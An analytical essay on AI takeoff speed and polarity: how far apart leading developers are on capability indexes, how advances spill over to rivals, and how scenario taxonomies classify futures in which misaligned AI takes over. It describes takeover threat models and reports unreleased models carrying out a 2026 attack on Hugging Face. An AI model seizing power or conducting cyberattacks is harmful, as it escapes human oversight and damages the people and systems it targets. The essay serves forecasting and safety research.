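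Whether Anthropic has sped up more than its rivals matters more for the number of winners. METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. Taken literally, this means Anthropic has been gaining 7 or 8 points a year on the industry as a whole. But Bot Mutiny reports that, according to METR, the difference may instead arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other developers tune their models more closely to the tests.

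### How close are the leaders?

OpenAI and Google have repeatedly overtaken each other. According to scores Epoch AI published in spring 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December, Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and GPT-5.4 Pro in March. The margins were tiny, and an earlier version of Epoch's index put GPT-5.2 two points behind Gemini 3 Pro instead of slightly ahead.

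The same scores show how far apart five developers were at the end of April 2026. The last column gives the time since another developer had first released a model at least as good.

| Developer | Best public model | Score | Capability gap (points behind GPT-5.5 Pro) | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro (23 April) | 159.4 | 0 | None |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro (19 February) | 156.6 | 2.7 | None |
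| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (16 April) | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark (8 April) | 155.1 | 4.2 | 2 months |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 (20 April) | 151.6 | 7.8 | 5 months |

Gemini 3.1 Pro shows why the last two columns can differ. It was the best model when it came out, so it had no lag, but two months later it was 2.7 points behind. The scores are also quite uncertain. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5 Pro is about 156 to 167, and for Claude Opus 4.7 about 153 to 164.

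By the autumn, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. That 2-point gap would take about seven weeks to close at the old pace of 15 points a year, but under four weeks at 29 points a year. In November, the companies' newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied.

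Anthropic's best public model had been 3.6 points behind Google's a year earlier. The gap between Anthropic and its best rival shrank while progress was accelerating. If speed were helping a leader pull away, the gap should have widened, though a shrinking gap would also be expected if Anthropic were on its way past everyone else.

Models that tie on the index can still perform very differently on real work. Hong (2026) graded six models by hand on tasks that Epoch's staff do in their jobs, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) had found that the previous versions both scored 65%. The capability gap grew from zero to 17 percentage points in about a month, but OpenAI was only one version behind,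 since its new model matched Anthropic's previous one.

OpenAI does better on other tests. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, biology and finance, but found it poor at software engineering. Lee had found the same weakness in GPT-6 Astra, which led overall but was 3 points behind Fable 5.1 on software engineering. This gap may matter more than the overall score, because software engineering is a large part of AI research.

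### Chinese and open-weight models

Developers further behind include the Chinese companies, most of which publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14.

These are lead times, which can change differently from the gap in capability. Scientific American reported that the best Chinese models trailed the best American one by nearly 20 percentage points on one test in 2023, and that the American lead in quality later disappeared. But scores on such a test can't exceed 100%, so once the leader reaches that maximum, its rivals can close the gap in scores even if they are always seven months behind.

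Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) reports that open-weight models were an average of three months behind between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months behind in early 2026. The average capability gap grew from about 7 points to 8.

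That one-point rise is probably misleading, because Epoch AI revised the index in between. Epoch had compared the 7-point gap to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are less than 3 points apart in the spring 2026 scores. The 8-point gap is similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. If o3 is a fair guide to the older models, the capability gap may have more than doubled, while the lead time grew by only a month.

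The gap also changes a lot from one release to the next. When Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, it was 6 points behind GPT-5.2 Pro. By March it was 9.5 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Kimi K2.6 narrowed the gap to about 6 points on 20 April, and three days later GPT-5.5 Pro widened it to nearly 8.

Lead times have a similar problem. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that a follower's score rarely matches any of the leader's models exactly, so one can measure the lag from the nearest better model, the nearest worse one, or a smooth curve through all of them. Kimi K2.6 came five months after the first better model, Gemini 3 Pro, but more than eight months after GPT-5, which was slightly worse. The American frontier passed Kimi's level sometime between those two releases. A one-month change in an average lag is small compared with this uncertainty.

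The lag also depends on the skill. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, where the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. If the score rose steadily, a seven-month lag amounts to about 36 percentage points.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that followers were catching up. NDTV reports that it judged leading Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, to be level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, so the middle of the range fell from 8 months to 5.5. If the whole industry has sped up 1.4 times and spillover has sped up equally, a lag of 8 months should have fallen to about 5.7. The ranges are wide, so the close match is partly luck, but the lag did shrink, as the spillover prediction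 requires.

Some Americans see the opposite trend. An online discussion of a US government evaluation from May 2026 is titled *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*. One participant took the evaluation to mean that DeepSeek's models do well on public tests but worse on tests their developers have not seen. The participant added that a less charitable reader might point out that only the US government can run some of those tests.

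So far, the evidence on the leading American companies favours the prediction that spillover keeps pace, because progress has sped up without widening the gaps between their public models. The evidence on Chinese and open-weight models is mixed. Epoch's figures suggest they fell slightly further behind in early 2026, while the AI Security Institute's suggest they have caught up.

### Models the public cannot use

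All these comparisons leave out the developers' strongest models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. An Anthropic mathematician used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems.

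If developers wait before releasing their models, the real lag is

real lead time = public lead time + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the public releases of open-weight models trail those of closed models by four months. If closed developers hold their models back for three months and open-weight developers publish at once, the real lead is seven months. At 29 points a year, the capability gap is about 17 points, instead of the 10 implied by release dates. If two companies wait equally long, the lag between their public releases equals the real one.

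The delays vary. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra in August 2026 because of the model's possible cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That month, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it was using heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, though the improvement was smaller than the one from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year.

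We don't know which company has the better unreleased models. Since both have them, the two may still be close to each other while moving further ahead of everyone else. There would then be a few dominant projects instead of many, and possibly none outside the United States.

The companies may also start to hold models back for longer. Mills describes a debate about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, because many employees doubt that anyone can release them safely. The companies could still sell products built on those models in fields such as science and mathematics. They would earn some of the revenue Christiano thought a hoarding project would have to give up, while rivals would learn much less from them.

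### How advances reach rivals

Keeping a model private makes *distillation* harder. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, which can be much cheaper than discovering how to produce such answers itself. Competitors can collect millions of answers from a model that is sold to the public, but they have no access to one that its developer only uses internally.

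Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research requires. A follower can also speed up its own research, then, by paying the leader for the use of these models. This arrangement resembles the earlier case of a leader that sells its AI to everybody, except that today's leaders keep their best models for themselves.

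Dario Amodei co-led the team at OpenAI that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, then left with several colleagues to found Anthropic, whose models now compete with OpenAI's for first place. Staff who leave take methods and judgement with them that aren't in published papers. But Anthropic took years to catch up, and a takeoff might not last that long.

Publication can now work with very little human effort. By the time Epoch had finished its experiment on inventing a training technique, newer models had come out that had probably read about the human technique in their training data. GPT-6 Astra achieved the highest score in the experiment by partly recreating that technique, which it did not mention. Any developer that trains on recent papers can pass a published idea on to its AI researchers in this way. (Knowing the idea was not enough, though. Owen and Bye found that even these models fell short of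 the original result.)

The leading developers are publishing less of what would help their rivals, as leading projects do when they "go quiet" in Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". But Chinese developers that publish their weights are still adding to public research, and American companies can study those models as easily as anyone else.

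Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. The recipe may be more valuable, because a thief can use it to train further models, while stolen weights soon become outdated. Kokotajlo assumed that spies would still work at a human pace, but this now looks less certain because AI agents can break into computers themselves. Mills notes that unreleased models carried out the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

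### Computing power and revenue

Using more computing power has not reliably given developers a lead. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took more than seven times as much computation to train as OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, yet it scored 2.6 points lower. In January 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 2 points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh as much computation. By these estimates, OpenAI's much larger training run put it less than six months ahead of Moonshot.

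Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, and it has none for most of the recent American models. The figures also leave out the computing power that developers use for experiments and for running AI systems that do research, which is likely to matter more as research becomes automated.

In Cotra's simple model, if labour and computing power contribute equally to discovery, a company with ten times its rival's computing power and the same number of human researchers makes discoveries about 3.2 times as fast (the square root of 10). If AI does all the research, computing power also supplies the labour. With equally good AI, the company can then run ten times as many AI researchers and ten times as many experiments as its rival, so it makes discoveries ten times as fast. Automation could therefore turn a modest advantage in research speed into a large one, even if no company's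 share of the world's chips changes.

Those shares might change too, because revenue pays for chips. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. If that continued, Anthropic's revenue would grow about threefold relative to OpenAI's every year. Such a difference could eventually leave one company far ahead, but until now it has helped a smaller company catch up with a larger one. The company that starts ahead therefore does not necessarily gain the most from reinvesting its revenue.

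### Why a close race may not stay close

Today's small leads would matter much more if the leader's research suddenly became ten times as fast, as in the earlier example of two projects six months apart. Even with a lead of one month and a starting pace of 1.25 points a month, the leader would be 12.5 points ahead by the time the follower accelerated too, which is more than the gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6.

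At the pace Agent-4 reaches in *AI 2027*, a one-month lead would equal about 65 points. That is about twice the rise from the first version of GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, which was about 33 points.

These gaps could stay small if the lead time fell from a month to a few days, but today's figures give little reason to expect that. The measured lags come from a period when progress has at most roughly doubled in speed. Followers can currently catch up by querying the leaders' models, hiring their staff and reading at least some of their research. These methods are untested at ten times the present pace, and the companies are already discussing whether to keep their best models to themselves.

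## Why scenario taxonomies list speed and polarity separately

Nobody can yet measure how lead times will change if AI research becomes ten times as fast, so people have to plan for AI without knowing how closely takeoff speed and polarity are linked. They often start by sorting possible futures into types, and many treat speed and polarity as separate variables.

### Clarke and Martin's three variables

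In 2021, Clarke and Martin compared seven scenarios that all end in a takeover, meaning that AI systems whose goals are undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. They found that three variables were enough to tell the scenarios apart.

The taxonomy classifies scenarios by speed (here, whether capabilities jump suddenly above trend), polarity and alignment (how the AI's goals go wrong). In an outer alignment failure, developers train the AI on a badly chosen objective, and it learns to pursue that objective. In an inner alignment failure, the AI learns a goal other than the training objective.

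| | One AI system takes over | Several take over |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden jump** | "Brain in a box" (outer or inner failure) | "Flash Economy" (outer) |
| **No sudden jump** | "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage" (outer or inner) | "What failure looks like", part 1 (outer); "Another (outer) alignment failure story" (outer); "Production Web" (outer); "What failure looks like", part 2 (inner) |

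Every cell contains at least one scenario, but four of the five slow scenarios are multipolar. That count depends on what people chose to write about, so it doesn't show that a slow takeoff has an 80% chance of ending with several winners. Christiano wrote three of the four scenarios in the fullest cell. The four differ mainly in how misaligned the AIs are, and Clarke and Martin note that Kokotajlo's scenario, the only slow one with a single winner, could vary in the same way. If somebody wrote out four versions of it, the slow row would be evenly split, even though we would have learned nothing new about the world.

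In a follow-up, Clarke and Martin added four slow scenarios by varying other assumptions, such as how hard it is to take over and how strongly competition pushes companies to deploy dangerous AI. In one of them, an AI only slightly more capable than its rivals wins because it has "a single good trick". This raised the number of slow scenarios with one winner from one to two.

Writers also leave out plausible futures on purpose. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, excluded futures in which powerful open-weight models spread without large-scale misuse, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse mattered more to policymakers. The centre also decided against giving its scenarios probabilities.

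The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* lists the pace of AI progress and the concentration of AI development as separate uncertainties. It also states that its scenarios are not mutually exclusive and that the world could move from one to another, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures twice.

### What experts were asked

A survey of experts could in principle do better than a count of stories. In August 2020, Alexis Carlier, Clarke and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Their *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and to say how likely it was that each of several scenarios was the cause.

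| Scenario | Average probability |
|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" (one AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world) | 16% |
| "What failure looks like", part 1 | 18% |
| "What failure looks like", part 2 | 16% |
| War or deliberate misuse | 26% |
| Other | 25% |

Respondents did not answer separate questions about speed and polarity, so the 16% can't be taken as a figure for a fast takeoff with one winner, or the 34% as a figure for a slow takeoff with several. The "Superintelligence" option combined a single AI with a rapid rise, while the short descriptions of the two parts of "What failure looks like" mentioned AIs in the plural and left out speed. Anyone who expected one winner after a slow takeoff had to choose "other".

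The same averages are therefore compatible with opposite conclusions. Both examples here exclude war and misuse. If all of the 34% refers to slow takeoffs and "other" contains no takeovers, one AI wins in every fast takeoff and in no slow one. If half of the 34% refers to fast takeoffs and all of "other" refers to slow takeoffs with one winner, one AI wins in 48% of fast takeoffs and 60% of slow ones.

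Asking only about catastrophes can also show a link between speed and polarity that does not exist in general, even if the answers are perfectly accurate. Suppose all four combinations of speed and polarity are equally likely, so the number of winners does not depend on speed. If a fast takeoff with one winner has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other three combinations each have a 10% chance, then one AI wins in 80% of the catastrophes caused by fast takeoffs but only 50% of those caused by slow ones.

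The respondents also disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and for every scenario, at least one respondent gave an estimate of 70% or more. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain). Carlier, Clarke and Schuett advised readers to treat the results only as an indication of which scenarios people find most plausible.

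### How much does society speed up?

Martin compared two extremes to explain why he was so unsure how much a faster takeoff reduces the chance of a multipolar outcome.

At one extreme, AI makes technological progress 100 times as fast, but a one-year lead is still as easy to get as it is today. That lead would equal 100 years of progress at the old pace, which might well be enough to dominate the world. At the other extreme, the whole economy and society speed up 100 times, including how rivals learn from one another. A one-year lead would then be as hard to get as a 100-year lead is today, so the faster takeoff would not make a single winner more likely. Martin expected something in between, with research speeding up more than the sharing of technology.

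A simple formula covers both extremes and the cases between them. Suppose progress becomes *a* times as fast and spillover becomes *s* times as fast, and that a leader who would have been *L* years ahead is now *L*/*s* years ahead. In years of progress at the old pace, its lead is worth

effective lead = *L* × *a* / *s*

For a project that would have been one year ahead without any speed-up, this gives:

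| Speed-up of progress | Speed-up of spillover | Lead in calendar time | Effective lead at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | None | 1 year | 100 years |
| 100 times | 10 times | About 5 weeks | 10 years |
| 100 times | 100 times | Under 4 days | 1 year |
| 10 times | None | 1 year | 10 years |

By Kokotajlo's rough threshold of 30 years, only the project in the top row could dominate the world. A 100-fold speed-up with some extra spillover gives the leader the same effective lead as a 10-fold speed-up with no extra spillover. We need the ratio of *a* to *s* to predict the number of winners, but a taxonomy that records only speed leaves out *s*.

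### Reasons for separate axes

Separate axes allow every combination of speed and polarity. If Clarke and Martin had used a single scale running from "fast with one winner" to "slow with many", they could not have placed the "Flash Economy" or Kokotajlo's scenario on it.

Speed and polarity also have partly different causes. *AI risk model* (Sotala, 2016) lists several reasons there might be only one or a few AIs, at least for a while. Competitors might take a long time to find the crucial breakthrough, AI might need more hardware than most of them can afford, or regulators might allow only certain groups to develop it. A very short takeoff could also leave a single AI.

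In Sotala's model, a large number of AIs requires both a long takeoff and real competition. A slow takeoff under strict regulation could therefore end with very few AIs. Successful containment could lead to more AIs, because other projects would have time to catch up while the first AI was confined to a laboratory.

Sotala's 2018 scheme also separates the number of AIs from the source of their power. It has no category for speed, but its sources of power include an intelligence explosion and a gradual shift of power from humans to AI. In his examples, the explosion produces one AI and the gradual shift involves many, which fits the usual argument. But he also gives two examples in which AI becomes dangerous through a few crucial skills, one with a single AI and the other with several.

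Speed and polarity also call for different precautions. Clarke and Martin argue that a fast takeoff leaves no time to correct an AI after its release, so its goals have to be right from the start. In a slow takeoff, people can fix problems as they appear, but they may become overconfident if their fixes work only for a while.

Polarity affects how many AIs those precautions have to cover. According to *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026), if the world is heading towards one dominant AI, it makes sense to concentrate on aligning that AI, and to slow the race where possible so that alignment research can catch up. If many AIs instead compete and cooperate in a stable balance, their population might grow until resources run short, and aligning one of them would not prevent that.

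More projects also mean more chances for an accident. If each project has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its AI, the chance that at least one of ten projects does is 40%. This calculation depends on the number of projects, not on how quickly they progress.

Keeping the axes separate also lets people who disagree about the future use the same classification. Sarma and colleagues treat takeoff speed as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree. They compare AI scenarios to those of defence planners, who prepare for plausible and serious contingencies without waiting for agreement on the probabilities. Planning this way would be harder if the categories allowed only one winner in a fast takeoff.

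*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* combines speed and polarity. In its "dominance doctrine", AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, any gap between projects can only grow, and the first to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. This is a sensible way to classify experts, since many of them hold these beliefs together, but it works less well as a list of possible futures. Suppose AI progresses just as fast and stays under human control, but every advance leaks to rivals within days. That future doesn't fit the dominance doctrine, because nobody dominates, or the "extinction doctrine", because humans keep control. It is also too transformative for the "replacement doctrine", in which existing economic and political systems survive largely intact.

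A taxonomy can also assume a fast takeoff without having an axis for speed. *Governance Forms in the Age of Superintelligence*, a 2026 workshop paper by Inoue, borrows Aristotle's classification of governments by how many people rule and for whose benefit. But it defines the single-ruler scenario as the result of recursive self-improvement with exponential gains. A company that slowly sabotaged its competitors until it ruled the world alone would not meet this definition.

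Joe Carlsmith's report estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned, power-seeking AI without assuming a particular takeoff speed or number of dominant systems. Clarke and Martin at first linked it mainly to the second part of "What failure looks like", but Carlsmith replied that he had meant it to cover fast and slow takeoffs with one or many AIs. Some of his discussion responded to people who thought we would be safe as long as no single AI suddenly shot ahead. He neither assumed such a jump nor ruled it out.

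This approach suits an argument that some kind of catastrophe is possible. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen and Goldstein, likewise classifies futures in which humanity survives according to which premise of the argument for AI risk turns out to be false, such as the premise that AI will become extremely powerful. Neither approach gives enough detail to work out how many AI systems will end up dominant.

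### What separate axes can hide

The four combinations of speed and polarity in a table need not be equally likely, though readers may assume they are. Suppose fast and slow takeoffs each have a 50% chance, and that one AI wins in 80% of fast takeoffs but only 20% of slow ones. A fast takeoff with several winners then has a 10% chance. A planner who assigned 25% to each combination would overestimate that chance by a factor of two and a half. The planner would also underestimate the two combinations that the usual argument predicts, a fast takeoff with one winner and a slow takeoff with several, which have a 40% chance each.

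Conditional probabilities would avoid this mistake. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes* breaks the risk of catastrophe into a chain of conditional probabilities, including the chance that a loss of control becomes unrecoverable. A forecaster could do the same for takeoff by estimating the chance that it is fast, then the chance of one winner *given* that it is fast.

The absence of an important variable is harder to fix. The two scenarios that go against the usual argument are the "Flash Economy", which depends on fast spillover, and Kokotajlo's, which depends on a long lead. Clarke and Martin include neither spillover nor lead time in their three main variables or in the six others they list, which include competitive pressure and how similar the AIs are to one another.

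The Centre for Future Generations came closer to including lead time. It started with 25 factors that could influence AI policy, then kept nine that were as causally independent as possible. One is whether there is a "clear front-runner", meaning a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors. The centre dropped discontinuous takeoff, which it defined as going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, because it thought its main effect would be to make misalignment more likely. It also dropped decisive strategic advantage, which it thought superintelligence would probably bring.

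Its definition of a front-runner has a weakness, though, because it measures the lead only in calendar time. At the pace of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, a one-month lead amounts to about four years of progress, yet a developer with that lead would not count as a clear front-runner. A better definition would compare the lead with how quickly the leader is improving.

Nine yes-or-no factors give 512 combinations, so the centre had to discard most of them. It ruled out combinations with both a clear front-runner and an American lead over China of less than a year, unless there was an international agreement to coordinate AI development. These two conditions conflict if the front-runner is an American company, since that company would be at least a year ahead of China. But both would be true if the front-runner were Chinese, so what looked like a test of consistency relied on a forecast about who would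 lead.

The project's five scenarios still vary speed and concentration separately. They range from a plateau in AI capabilities to a rapid takeoff driven by self-improving AI (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). After Chinese developers released competitive open-weight models, the centre gave its takeoff scenario an ending with many developers around the world. In "Silicon Blackmail", progress is slower, but development becomes concentrated in a few private companies.

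### Adding the links

Another way to deal with correlated variables is to judge how well each pair of conditions fits together. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed experts from the public and private sectors as part of a much larger scenario study. The study's call for participants, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, describes 13 dimensions with 43 possible conditions in total. If nine dimensions had three conditions each and four had four, there would be about 5 million complete scenarios, but only about 850 pairs of conditions to check.

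It lists a fast takeoff with a moderate distribution of AI across different groups as one possible pair. Listing possible pairs helps rule out contradictions, but a possible pair can still be very unlikely.

*AI Alternative Futures* explains that respondents to the expert survey rated the plausibility and impact of each condition separately, so the survey could not show how likely the conditions were to occur together. Even if everyone agreed that a fast takeoff had a 50% chance and that a single winner had a 50% chance, the chance of both could be anything from zero to 50%. Kilian and colleagues found that experts were confident there would be many interacting AIs and less certain about a single powerful one, but this isn't evidence about whether polarity depends on speed.

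*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* belongs to a project that replaces the table with a network. Each node is a disputed hypothesis, and the links represent how the hypotheses affect one another. The network's output is the likelihood of various kinds of failure. In such a network, takeoff speed could affect polarity through several routes at once, for example by widening the gap between projects and by leaving spies less time to steal the leader's methods. Regulation and the cost of hardware could also affect polarity through routes that don't involve speed.

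The network would still need a number for each link. One of the most important would be how much spillover speeds up when AI research does, a quantity Martin found very uncertain.
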